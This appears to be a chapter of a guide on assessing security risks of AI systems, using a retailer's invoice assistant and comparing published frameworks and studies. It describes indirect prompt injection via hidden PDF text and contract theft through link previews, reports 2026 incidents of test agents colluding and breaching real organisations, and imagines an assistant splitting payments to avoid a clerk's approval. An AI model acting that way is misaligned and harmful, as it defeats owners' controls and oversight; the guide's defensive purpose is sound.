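| Question | Evidence | Answer | Rating | Action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders influence what the model reads? | An invented word emailed from outside appeared in the logged prompt | Yes | Raises the likelihood of the next harms | Keep supplier emails out of the searchable files | Accounts manager |
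| Can the content hide instructions? | White text in a PDF reached the model but not the clerk's screen | Yes | As above | Remove hidden text before the model reads a file | Development lead |
| Will the model follow them? | It obeyed a harmless planted request in 6 of 20 runs | Yes | As above | Keep the test for later use | Security lead |
| Could it pay the wrong person? | Settings show that the payment system releases all drafts at 6 pm | Yes | Impact high, likelihood high | Require approval for large payments, cap the rest | Finance director |
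| Could it send company files out? | A link preview on the clerk's page contacted a test server. The search account can open every contract | Yes | Impact high, likelihood moderate | Remove links and previews | IT manager |
| Could a wrong summary mislead a clerk? | The model writes "matches order", and it missed 2 of 20 altered prices | Yes | Impact moderate, likelihood moderate | Have ordinary software compare invoice and order | Development lead |
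| Could someone poison the training data? | The company trains no model. The contract bars the supplier from training on its data | Not through the company | Low for the company, unknown for the supplier | Ask the supplier how it checks its data | Procurement manager |
| Could prompts leak from the supplier? | The contract allows 30 days' storage | Yes | Impact high, likelihood low | Negotiate one day, then ask for acceptance of the rest | Finance director |
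| Could the output run as code? | HTML tags in a test invoice appeared as plain text | No | Closed | Retest if the page changes | Development lead |
| Could someone overload it? | A burst of test emails delayed invoices by two hours | Yes | Impact low, likelihood moderate | Limit emails per sender, let clerks take over | IT manager |
| Are the ordinary controls in place? | A review found one shared password | Partly | Impact moderate, likelihood low | Give each person a login | IT manager |

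The assessor rated a false payment as highly likely because anyone can email an invoice, the motive is obvious, and a sender who forges their address is unlikely to be caught. Someone who sends several such emails will probably succeed at least once. Fewer people would profit from stealing the contracts, so the assessor rated an attempt as only moderately likely. An attempt would probably work, and NIST's table gives a moderate overall likelihood for that combination.

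### A hurried answer

A hurried assessor might have filled in the payment row differently, giving "the tool only creates drafts" as the evidence, "no, a clerk sends every payment" as the answer, and "low" as the impact.

The evidence covers only what the assistant does, so it doesn't support that answer, which is about what a clerk does afterwards. A reviewer who notices the gap would ask for the payment system's settings and find that it sends all drafts at 6 pm unless somebody cancels them. That rule was reasonable when clerks typed the drafts, because they checked each invoice as they typed. Now that the assistant prepares the drafts, that check no longer happens, although nobody has changed the payment system.

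If the column had contained only "confirmed", the reviewer would have had nothing to check the answer against, so each entry should name a document, setting or test result that someone else can look up.

### The ratings before and after two changes

The retailer changes the clerk's page to show web addresses as plain text, without links or previews. It also requires a clerk to approve every payment above £2,000, and the system stops making smaller payments automatically once they total £40,000 in a day. Without the daily limit, an attacker could divide £250,000 into 125 payments of £2,000, none of which would need approval.

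| Risk | As planned | After removing links | After adding approval and the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| False payments | Impact high (up to £250,000 a day), likelihood high | No change | Impact moderate (up to £40,000 a day without approval), likelihood high |
| Stolen contracts | Impact high, likelihood moderate | Impact high, likelihood low | No change |

Removing links makes theft less likely, but the contracts are as valuable as before. Approval and the ceiling limit the loss from false payments, although a false invoice for £300 can still get through. If the retailer multiplied NIST's ten-point scores, where high is 8 and moderate is 5, false payments after the changes would score 5 × 8 = 40, and stolen contracts before the changes would score 8 × 5 = 40. These equal scores would hide the fact that the finance director can budget for a capped loss but not undo a leak.

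The assessor didn't lower the likelihood of theft immediately after the links were removed. A repeat test showed that the model also wrote the payment reference, which appears on the recipient's bank statement. A manipulated model could have leaked short pieces of a contract through that reference, so the application now generates it itself.

The £40,000 limit covers only automatic payments. If a clerk approves a large false invoice, the loss could still reach the bank's limit. The approval page therefore takes the amount, recipient and order from the company's own records wherever it can, and marks a tradesperson's bank account as unverified. If clerks had to approve all 100 payments, they would probably stop reading them, as many of Anthropic's testers seem to have stopped reading the commands they were asked to approve.

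The retailer can decide whether the approvals are worthwhile without a good estimate of how often attacks succeed. If each approval takes three minutes and staff time costs £30 an hour, twelve approvals a day take about 150 hours a year and cost £4,500. If clerks catch every large false payment, the changes reduce the largest daily loss by £210,000. They pay for themselves if the retailer would otherwise suffer more than one such loss every 47 years. If clerks catch only half, the threshold is one every 23 years.

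The finance director accepts the remaining risk of false payments until the end of March. The record lists the £40,000 limit, the possibility that a clerk approves a larger false payment, and the condition that staff keep checking the bank statement every morning.

### Changes that require reassessment

OWASP AI Exchange recommends repeating the assessment regularly and whenever a change warrants it. NIST's ideal is to start while the system is still being planned, then update the results to reflect what was built. Five kinds of change should always prompt a review of the relevant rows.

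| Change | Example at the retailer | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the hosted model with a newer version | The injection tests and the test with altered prices |
| Prompt | Developers tell the assistant to give priority to overdue invoices | The same tests, and a review of a complete logged prompt |
| Data source | The search now includes a folder of customer complaints | Who can write to it, what it can hide, what a leak would expose |
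| Tool | Someone connects an email tool so that the assistant can query invoices | Everything the system could do with its old and new tools together |
| Permission | Finance raises the approval threshold to £5,000 | The ratings for false payments, and the finance director's acceptance |

A small change needs only a small review. For example, a new model doesn't affect who can email an invoice, but a new email tool means reassessing the risk of stolen contracts, even if nothing else has changed.

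Some of these changes happen without involving the project team. The supplier may update the model without announcing it, so someone should compare the version in the logs with the one in the assessment. The people who run the payment system may change its release rules without knowing that the assistant depends on them. The register should list those rules as a condition of the acceptance, and the payment system's owner should have to tell the finance director before changing them.

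## Choosing among the published frameworks

The four questions and the threat list produce findings in the team's own words. An assessor can then use a published framework to check for known threats the team missed and to label the findings in terms that auditors, customers and suppliers will recognise.

OWASP AI Exchange describes the standards and guidelines for AI security as complex, inconsistent, fragmented and incomplete. The description is fair, even though it helps promote the Exchange as the remedy. The main frameworks are easier to choose among when sorted by what they supply: questions, short lists of risks, catalogues of attacks, requirements to test, or sets of controls.

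### Questions

The AI Exchange is for people in security, privacy, engineering, testing and governance. It has more than 300 pages and covers every kind of AI, including rule-based systems. Its questions, which the previous threat list drew on, require little machine learning knowledge, though some of the pages on controls require more. Answering the questions produces a list of relevant threats with controls for each, but no pass mark. The AI Exchange also offers a chatbot that interviews users about their system. The chatbot requires a Google account, so a team should check its own policy before describing a confidential system there.

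Google's SAIF self-assessment is an online questionnaire for organisations that build or use AI. It returns a list of likely risks and suggested measures. Whoever fills it in needs to know how the organisation gets its data and runs its models, and nobody checks the answers. The accompanying primer is for security practitioners as well as developers, and includes risks that a security review might miss, such as training on data without the right to use it or keeping data for too long.

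PLOT4ai is a library of threats written as questions on cards, for workshops with developers, legal staff and product staff. Most participants need no machine learning background. The cards cover privacy and ethics as well as security and are good for starting a discussion, but they have less technical detail than the AI Exchange.

### Short lists and attack catalogues

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications gives developers and managers a quick introduction to ten prominent risks. Readers need only a general idea of how such applications work. The AI Exchange points out that the list is deliberately incomplete. The list also covers only LLMs, so it doesn't apply to the furniture retailer's refund classifier.

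The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications does the same for agents, with entries such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and poisoned memory. Its readers need to understand tools and credentials. With either list, a team still has to work out which of the ten entries matters most in its own system.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, based on real attacks and on demonstrations by security researchers. It is easiest to use for analysts who already know MITRE's ATT&CK, the equivalent for conventional attacks. It gives them identifiers for incident reports and ideas for tests. It covers deliberate attacks, but *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE guide (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), notes that accidents can have similar consequences.

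NIST AI 100-2 defines the terms for attacks on machine learning and discusses the limits of known defences. It is mainly for researchers, specialists and people who write standards, and it assumes more machine learning knowledge than anything else described here. It is useful for looking up what a term means, but it contains no procedure for assessing a system.

A research review can fill gaps in these catalogues. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz et al., 2025) reviews 198 papers on attacks and defences and classifies the threats by severity and by use, such as chatbots, document retrieval and agents. This classification helps a team that knows what it is building but not which attacks apply.

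### Requirements and tests

OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a checklist of technical requirements for developers, architects and security professionals. It has three levels of strictness and covers everything from training data to monitoring. An assessor needs access to the people who built the system, and ends up with a list of the requirements the system meets and those it fails. AISVS doesn't show which threats deserve attention first.

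The OWASP AI Testing Guide is for the people who run the tests. It has test cases for the application, model, infrastructure and data. A security tester can run many of the application tests, but some of the model tests need a specialist. The team still has to decide how many successful attacks are too many.

### Control sets

SAFE-AI is for security and AI professionals who plan or assess protections, especially in US federal agencies. Those agencies choose their controls from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. Kressel and colleagues identified 100 controls in the catalogue that AI may affect, and wrote interview questions with expected answers. An experienced federal assessor can use these within a familiar process, though the guide also advises bringing in AI specialists. SAFE-AI does not cover fairness or explainability.

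In SAFE-AI, the row for model poisoning lists only one control, which covers the supply chain, while the row for backdoors lists more than a dozen, so an assessor should read neighbouring rows too. A few entries refer to one of Google's document-reading products and to the US tax authority, and other organisations will have to adapt these.

NIST has begun to produce its own guidance on AI security. The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and suits managers who already use that framework. It helps them set priorities but doesn't provide detailed tests. The control overlays adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI, such as an assistant or an agent. They give more specific instructions but are written for readers who already know the catalogue.

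The UK's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI has 13 voluntary principles for organisations that develop or operate AI systems. The principles require little machine learning knowledge to read and make clear who should do what at each stage of a system's life. They contain little on how to test the result. The European standards body ETSI has turned the code into a standard, EN 304 223, with more formal requirements that a customer can put in a contract.

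### Which edition to cite

The last two rows of this table come from standards catalogues in 2026. The other dated rows give editions or drafts that had appeared by early 2026, and the publishers may have replaced some of them since.

| Framework | Edition or status |
|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange, MITRE ATLAS | Updated continuously, so record the date |
| SAIF self-assessment, PLOT4ai | Online tools, so save the questions with the answers |
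| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2025 edition |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | First edition, December 2025 |
| NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025 edition |
| OWASP AISVS | In development during 2025, so name the exact version |
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | Version 1, November 2025 |
| MITRE SAFE-AI | April 2025 |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| NIST control overlays | In development since August 2025, one use at a time |
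| UK code of practice | January 2025, voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard, announced January 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | First edition, 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 |

ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems throughout their life, for organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. ISO (2026) lists it as published, at 204 Swiss francs, but it is new enough that many suppliers' documents will still call it a draft. Before publication, the independent site ISO27001security expected it to have about a page on each threat, covering consequences, detection and mitigation. Because the standard gives guidance, a supplier's claim to "comply" with it proves little without details of what the supplier did.

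The European draft, prEN 18282, has a narrower audience. According to its page at DIN, the German standards body, it is mainly for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market, and it leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. It is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately addresses a vulnerability.

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* dates the start of the formal consultation to 7 May 2026 and planned publication to 12 January 2027. It also marks the draft as not harmonised, which means that following it does not yet create a legal presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act. Critics of the draft may have to wait for changes. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary arrangement under which a positive consultation removes the need for a final vote, and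 any comments go into the next version. A company can plan with the draft, but it shouldn't claim conformity with it.

The AI Exchange says it contributed 70 pages to each of these two standards, and its founder is working on both. If all three recommend the same control, the consistency is useful, but the recommendations aren't independent.

### STRIDE with AI in the diagram

STRIDE is an older method from Microsoft that many security teams already know. Its name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, and the assessor considers each one for every component and connection on the system map. It works for AI systems if the map includes prompts, retrieved documents, models and tools. For the retailer's invoice assistant, the assessor might ask the questions below.

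| Threat | Question about the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (pretending to be someone else) | Can a stranger's email pass as a regular supplier's? |
| Tampering (changing data or code) | Can an outsider add text to a file the model will read? |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | Could staff show which invoice led to a payment? |
| Information disclosure | Can contract text leave through a link or payment reference? |
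| Denial of service | Can one sender's attachments hold up everyone else's? |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining more access) | Can a sender use the search account's permissions through the model? |

STRIDE doesn't list AI attacks, so the assessor needs another source for them. Nagaraja and Bahsi applied STRIDE to each element of their hospital assistant, then added entries from MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs. They placed the resulting threats at eight boundaries between components. A smaller team can do the same with a diagram and a few printed pages.

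Some AI problems don't fit the six categories well. A spammer who rewords an email to get past a filter hasn't tampered with anyone's data, and a model's misreading of a price with no attacker involved doesn't clearly belong in any category. An indirect injection fits several. Recording it once, with all the categories that apply, is better than arguing over which is correct.

### What MAESTRO adds for agents

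MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers: the underlying models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of agents and users. The assessor looks for threats in each layer, then for attacks that move between layers.

That last step is the main benefit. Suppose an agent saves a stranger's text in shared memory, a second agent reads it and calls a payment tool, and a third agent checks the log and reports no problems. A review of each component on its own could easily miss that the stranger's text can influence the payment. MAESTRO also prompts the team to consider that an attacker might manipulate the monitoring agent.

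MAESTRO assumes that someone taking part in the review understands the agents' architecture. For the retailer's first support assistant, which drafts replies for staff to send, several of MAESTRO's layers would be nearly empty, and STRIDE would be enough. MAESTRO is worth the extra work when agents share memory, pass tasks to one another or use other companies' agents.

### Scoring whole attack paths

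STRIDE and MAESTRO help a team find threats, but they don't show how one threat leads to another. Nagaraja and Bahsi's 2026 framework connects the threats into paths and scores each path. They apply it to a hospital assistant that answers questions, reads patient records and uses outside tools.

1. Choose the outcomes an attacker might want. Theirs are interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and blocking access to records.
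2. Draw a tree for each outcome, showing what the attacker needs first and what they do next. Mark where a defence could interrupt the attack.
3. Give each step the ease-of-attack score of a similar published vulnerability.
4. Combine the scores into one for the whole path, which its hardest stage limits, as described earlier.
5. Add the impact once, at the end of the path.

The scores use version 3.1 of CVSS. Its formula for how easy an attack is to carry out is

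E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

where the factors represent how close the attacker must be, how complicated the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether another person has to do something. An ordinary CVSS score gives each flaw its own impact. Here, a stolen session has the same ease score whether it leads to a leak or to altered medical advice, and only the outcome at the end of the path has an impact. This avoids counting the same damage at every step.

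The resulting numbers are less helpful than the trees. Of the 15 paths, 13 score 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting a web session (5.9) and flooding the system with prompts (6.5). The highest possible ease score is 3.89, and every outcome has a fixed impact of 3.60, so no path can score above 7.5. Under ordinary CVSS scoring, an equally easy attack could reach 9.8 if it seriously affected the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that the scores cluster and recommend looking at how much each defence lowers them.

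Even those changes need checking, because the formula counts the injection that follows entry as complicated if most of the ways into the system are complicated. In the hospital model, one of the five ways in is already complicated. Making two others complicated, while leaving the easiest alone, would lower the path's ease score from 3.89 to 2.22. Securing the easiest way in would lower it only to 2.84. A real attacker would use the easiest way, so the formula can give the less effective fix the better score. Ties also count as complicated, which Nagaraja and Bahsi call conservative, although it makes the risk look smaller.

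Logging and alerts don't change the score, because they don't make any attack harder. The study also reports no trial with working assessors. The trees are still worth drawing for the few outcomes that would do the most harm, because they show where one control would interrupt several attacks. The organisation's own impact ratings are a better guide than the scores for deciding which outcome to deal with first.

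### One finding under four sets of labels

Suppose the retailer had launched its invoice assistant without removing link previews. A stranger sends a PDF with hidden instructions. The model finds a confidential contract and puts part of it in a web address, which the clerk's page requests automatically. A reviewer using each of four frameworks would label the finding as follows.

| Framework | The planted instruction | The theft |
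|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | Indirect prompt injection, an input threat | The harm that the injection causes |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2025 | LLM01, Prompt Injection | LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| MITRE ATLAS, 2025 names | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | AML.T0057, LLM Data Leakage, or AML.T0025, Exfiltration via Cyber Means |
| MITRE SAFE-AI | Indirect Prompt Injection | Sensitive Information Disclosure |

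All four frameworks cover attacks in which text from an outsider takes control of the model's behaviour, but their codes are less precise about how the text got there. LLM01 covers both direct and indirect injection, and SAFE-AI gives both forms the same ATLAS identifier, so the report should always label indirect injection as "indirect". Moia and colleagues found that researchers also often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which can confuse comparisons with published attacks.

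The labels for the theft differ more. An assessor using ATLAS could reasonably choose either identifier. SAFE-AI links its row on sensitive information disclosure to a third, "External Harms", and uses "LLM Data Leakage" for exposed metadata. The assistant's access to every contract might also count as excessive agency, which SAFE-AI and the OWASP list both list separately. A manager who counts labels could therefore mistake one finding for three or four.

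Choosing controls by label can leave a gap as well. For indirect injection, SAFE-AI lists six:

- least privilege (AC-06)
- review of audit records (AU-06)
- restrictions on who can make changes (CM-05)
- protection against malicious code (SI-03)
- system monitoring (SI-04)
- input validation (SI-10)

None of these directly blocks the web request that carried the contract out. The closest control, information flow enforcement (AC-04), is in the row on disclosure. According to SAFE-AI's table, NIST's standard selections, called baselines, include least privilege, input validation and information flow enforcement only for moderate-impact and high-impact systems. If somebody classed the invoice assistant as low impact, it would get none of the three automatically.

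The finding should start with a plain sentence, such as "A stranger's invoice can make the assistant send contract text to an outside server," which will still make sense after the next edition of a framework renumbers its labels. The labels can follow, each with the edition of its framework.

### Combinations for different teams

A small firm that uses hosted models can start with the AI Exchange's questions to rule out threats that don't apply. It can then report its findings under the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which most customers and suppliers will know. Both are free. If the firm also uses a classifier, it should keep the AI Exchange's labels for threats such as evasion. Working through a full control set would probably take time that the firm could better use to narrow permissions.

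**A regulated organisation** should start from the controls that its auditors already examine. For a US federal agency, those are SP 800-53 with SAFE-AI, and NIST's overlays as they become final. A British or European organisation can use ETSI EN 304 223 and consult ISO/IEC 27090 for more explanation of each threat. A company that sells high-risk systems in the EU should also follow prEN 18282. In each case, the AI Exchange's questions are worth answering first, because otherwise the organisation may document dozens of controls for threats it doesn't face. ATLAS identifiers are useful in incident reports because other security teams will recognise them.

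When part of the system belongs to a supplier, Kressel and colleagues recommend dividing each control between the supplier and the customer. For example, the supplier might log what happens inside the hosted model while the customer logs tool calls. A single "yes" next to "logging" could hide that neither records the retrieved documents.

**A team building agents** needs more help with design and testing. It can use STRIDE on the system map, add MAESTRO if several agents interact, and check the result against the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The Agents Rule of Two then shows which agents need limits or supervision. Once the design is stable, AISVS provides requirements for the developers and the AI Testing Guide provides tests.

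## How well checklists work and what they miss

Researchers have tested how many threats beginners find with STRIDE, the six-category method described earlier. The beginners missed many, even with STRIDE's catalogue of specific threats in front of them.

### What beginners find with STRIDE

The experiments use two measures:

precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported ÷ all threats that apply

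Low precision wastes developers' time on threats that aren't real. Low recall is worse for security, because nobody works on a threat that the assessment missed.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how well a checklist works and what it misses with 57 master's students in computer science, who worked in small teams to analyse an online publishing system for newspapers. They had three lectures and a four-hour lab session, which was more training than most practitioners at Microsoft had, and about ten days to finish. Security experts then marked their reports against the threats in the catalogue that applied to the system.

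In the first two years of the study, the average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. In the third year, the system already had login and access controls, and average precision was 0.76 and average recall was 0.31.

All the missed threats were in the catalogue, so a longer checklist wouldn't have helped. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the teams. Their recall figures also don't count threats outside the catalogue, which is a bigger worry with a newer technology.

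The teams didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. They rated the steps as easy or normal, and the teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to identify more of them. One team reported 53 correct threats and missed 2, while another reported 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did no better. An assessor's confidence and the time they spent are therefore poor evidence that an assessment is complete.

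*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated a 2018 experiment that compared two ways of working through the system diagram. One group considered each component in turn, and the other considered each exchange between components. Neither experiment found a significant difference in precision.

| Study | Participants | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
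| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 41 students in 10 teams | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 16 students in 4 teams | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| The 2018 experiment | 110 students | 0.62 by component, 0.58 by exchange | Differed significantly between the two groups |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 students in 22 teams | 0.40 by component, 0.43 by exchange | Not measured |

The students in the replication weren't necessarily worse at the task, despite their lower precision. They worked mostly in pairs for about two hours, while the 2018 teams had three to five members and about four hours. Mbaka and Tuma also marked a threat as wrong if the students hadn't described it properly. One team listed 70 threats, of which 7 were correct.

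Experienced people may do better. Mbaka and Tuma mention a study of 25 practitioners that used a different method and reported very high accuracy. But a security practitioner who is new to AI threats may perform more like the students than like an expert.

None of these studies is a controlled trial of an AI-specific checklist, so the figures here, including the recall of 0.36, can't be taken as the share of threats that the OWASP questions or the four-question chain will find.

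### What a structured method improves

The third year of the study also gives some evidence for checklists. Before using STRIDE, the four teams were told to write security requirements for login and access, but all four neglected the login requirements. After the STRIDE analysis, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of login attempts. The comparison had no control group, and the students knew the system better by then, so STRIDE may not explain all of the improvement.

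The order of work seems to matter too. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports an industrial case study in which participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until the end. The second group found more medium and low-priority threats and finished earlier. An assessor with only one afternoon therefore has a reason to begin with the most harmful outcomes and work backwards.

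A team can make a rough estimate of what it has missed by having two people complete the assessment separately. Suppose one finds 12 threats, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's threats, which suggests that their 10 are about half of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together, the two people found 16 different threats, so about 4 are probably missing. This estimate assumes that they search independently and that all threats are equally easy to find. Two people with the same checklist tend to overlook the same things, so the number missing is likely to be higher. It helps if one of them runs the system and the other has never seen it.

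### What practitioners know about AI threats

Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Grosse and colleagues (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* and found that prior knowledge of the subject influenced how they saw the threats. This is one argument for a checklist, since people are unlikely to look for an attack they've never heard of. Both surveys predate the widespread use of LLM agents, so they are poor evidence of what practitioners know today.

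By 2026, organisations had plenty of guidance but had trouble using it. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, describe many documents that overlap, sometimes conflict, and often set goals without explaining how to reach them. Their research centre, CSET at Georgetown University, had earlier condensed more than 7,700 recommendations from 52 documents into 258, but a small team would struggle to check even those. The 2026 guide links practical steps to a stage of the project and to the teams likely to do the work. It reviews published guidance and doesn't test what practitioners know.

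Assessors need more than knowledge of threats. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) cites a case study that identified 21 challenges in adopting Microsoft's method and concluded that people need to properly understand how to identify the threats to their own system. The people who run a data source or a payment system often have facts the assessor needs but may not know that those facts matter.

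### Tools that interview the assessor

The OWASP AI Exchange has a chatbot, Threat Advisor, that asks about the user's system and then suggests threats, risk ratings and protections based on the Exchange's guidance. It runs on NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions using a chosen set of documents.

The security company ReversingLabs collected opinions from several specialists, who mostly regard Threat Advisor as a useful start for teams without an AI security expert. Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock warns that it can analyse only the information it is given, and that most organisations struggle to describe their own data flows. Jeff Williams, the founder of OWASP, calls it an early prototype and points out that the most serious risks to an application are often unrelated to AI. Joshua Marpet of Finite State advises asking the same question in several ways, because the wording of a description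 affects the answer.

These are opinions, and the article gives no figures for how many threats the chatbot finds or gets wrong. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight language models on a related task, classifying threats to 5G mobile networks using STRIDE. The study tried 52 configurations, including models adapted to telecommunications or security. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling, and some answers were invalid.

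That experiment didn't test Threat Advisor or AI threats, and classifying a threat is only one part of an assessment. Its results are still a reason to have someone check each suggestion before it goes into the risk register.

A team can test an interviewing chatbot on a system that it has already assessed by hand. At the furniture retailer, the serious fault in the first plan for the invoice assistant was that the payment system released all drafts at 6 pm. The team can tell the chatbot that "the tool only creates drafts" and see whether it asks what happens to the drafts afterwards, as a good interviewer would. If it doesn't, the team knows to ask that kind of question itself.

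The output is a chat conversation, so someone also has to copy the findings into the risk register by hand, and some can get lost on the way. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs recommends using the tool before the design is fixed, then having engineers compare its list of threats with how the system actually runs.

### When completed boxes record only activity

The main objection to checklists is that people can complete one without making anything safer. *An Architectural Checklist for AI Security*, a chapter of an online book, gives the example of a company that spent six months on an AI security programme and later suffered a breach. Staff had marked tasks as "complete" once they had written the policy, and nobody had checked whether the technical control existed. The chapter doesn't name the company or give a source, so the story is only an illustration. But the student team that got 63 of its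 70 threats wrong shows that people can fill in a form at length without analysing much.

The objection applies most strongly to questions such as "Do you have a process for reviewing tool permissions?" A "yes" can be true even if nobody has followed the process for a year. The chapter recommends asking for a demonstration instead, on the principle that "if you can't demonstrate a capability, you don't have it." For training data, the reviewer picks one example at random and asks someone to trace it to its source the same day. For a written policy, the reviewer asks which technical control enforces it.

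Every answer should also have a named owner, who confirms the evidence and reports any change. The chapter also recommends repeating the questions regularly.

These habits reduce the problem but don't remove it. A screenshot can be genuine and still show the wrong account, and an owner may sign without looking. A team can also collect excellent evidence for unimportant questions. Evidence and ownership give a second person something to check, but none of the studies above measured how much they improve an assessment, so the case for them rests on reasoning.

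### Signs of a failed assessment

*Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) repeats a well-known outline of the process that ends with the question "Did we do a good enough job?" A manager who knows little about AI can begin to answer it by looking for a few signs in the file.

| Sign | What may have happened | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer is "yes" | The assessor assumed the worst throughout and ruled nothing out | The fact that would change each answer, and the action that each "yes" led to |
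| The file contains no logged prompts | The assessor worked from the design document | A complete prompt from the running system, with each passage traced to its source |
| Nobody repeated a test after a fix | Someone closed the finding when the developers said they had finished | A new test result with the date and the model version |
| All the evidence consists of policies | The policies exist, but the controls may not | A live demonstration of two or three controls |
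| The system is the same as before | Nobody with the authority to change it read the findings | The owner's decision on each serious risk |

Some "yes" answers are sensible, such as the default "yes" to whether the model will follow planted instructions. But an assessor who answers "yes" to training data poisoning when the organisation trains no models probably didn't look at the facts. Developers also can't tell where to begin when a file is full of "yes" answers.

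One of these signs on its own may have an innocent explanation, such as a supplier not letting customers see the prompt. In that case, the assessor should note this in the file and describe the indirect test they ran instead.

### When there is no outside attacker

The largest gap in the four questions is that they cover only attacks. They follow text from an outsider into the model and out through its tools, so even good answers miss damage that an agent does without an attacker. In 2026, AI developers reported cases in which their own agents did serious damage this way.

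In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

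Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during security tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April.

In these tests, the agents went beyond the task their developers had given them. An assessor who asked who could plant instructions would have been looking for the wrong threat.

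It's hard to say how likely this is in an ordinary business system. These agents were highly capable, and their developers had asked them to attack computers, though not the ones they attacked. The furniture retailer's support assistant only looks things up and drafts replies, so it has far fewer ways to cause harm. An agent that can run code, use the internet and work for hours without supervision is much more like the systems in the reports.

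### The extra question

These incidents suggest adding a question to the assessment: what could the system do if the model itself oversteps, by taking a significant action that nobody asked for and that goes beyond the task? The assessor can reuse the list of permissions from the fourth question, but some of the conclusions will change.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two treats an agent that reads only trusted content as lower risk. But keeping out untrusted text doesn't help if the model itself takes actions it wasn't authorized to take. In that case, the agent can do as much damage as one that reads strangers' email.

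Suppose the retailer tells its invoice assistant to get every invoice paid by the end of the month. A clerk has to approve any payment above £2,000, so the assistant splits a £6,000 invoice into three payments of £2,000. The assistant has avoided a control that the finance director relies on, even though nobody attacked the system. The £40,000 daily limit on automatic payments still works, whatever the reason for the payments. The retailer could also have the software total the payments for each invoice before deciding whether a clerk must approve them.

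The assessor can answer the extra question with these checks.

1. Write down what the agent may do and where, in enough detail that a reviewer could recognise an action outside those limits. "Help with invoices" is too vague.
2. Review test environments as carefully as live ones. Remove real credentials, then try from inside to reach an outside server that the team controls. The attempt should fail.
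3. Check whether agents that are supposed to be separate share a folder, a database or an account through which they could pass messages.
4. Make sure that the agent's account can't change its own permissions, edit its logs or disable the controls that stop it.
5. Stop the agent during a normal task and measure how long it takes for all its actions to end, including any jobs that it started elsewhere.

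For the retailer's support assistant, this may take less than an hour. A team whose agents can run code will probably need much longer, particularly for the test environment, which people often treat as safe because it holds no customer data.

### What the NIST document on rogue agents adds

On 16 October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a document about agents that overstep, with two other US agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's official term for AI, so the title doesn't refer only to a future machine. The press was discussing the document in December 2026, for example in a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026).

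According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the results of prompt injection count as instructed and are left to the four questions. The document also defines a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

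The document has ten voluntary practices for preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Several go further than an ordinary security review.

- Operators should expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes frequently.
- Agents should have no access to the systems that monitor them, and operators should treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the monitor.
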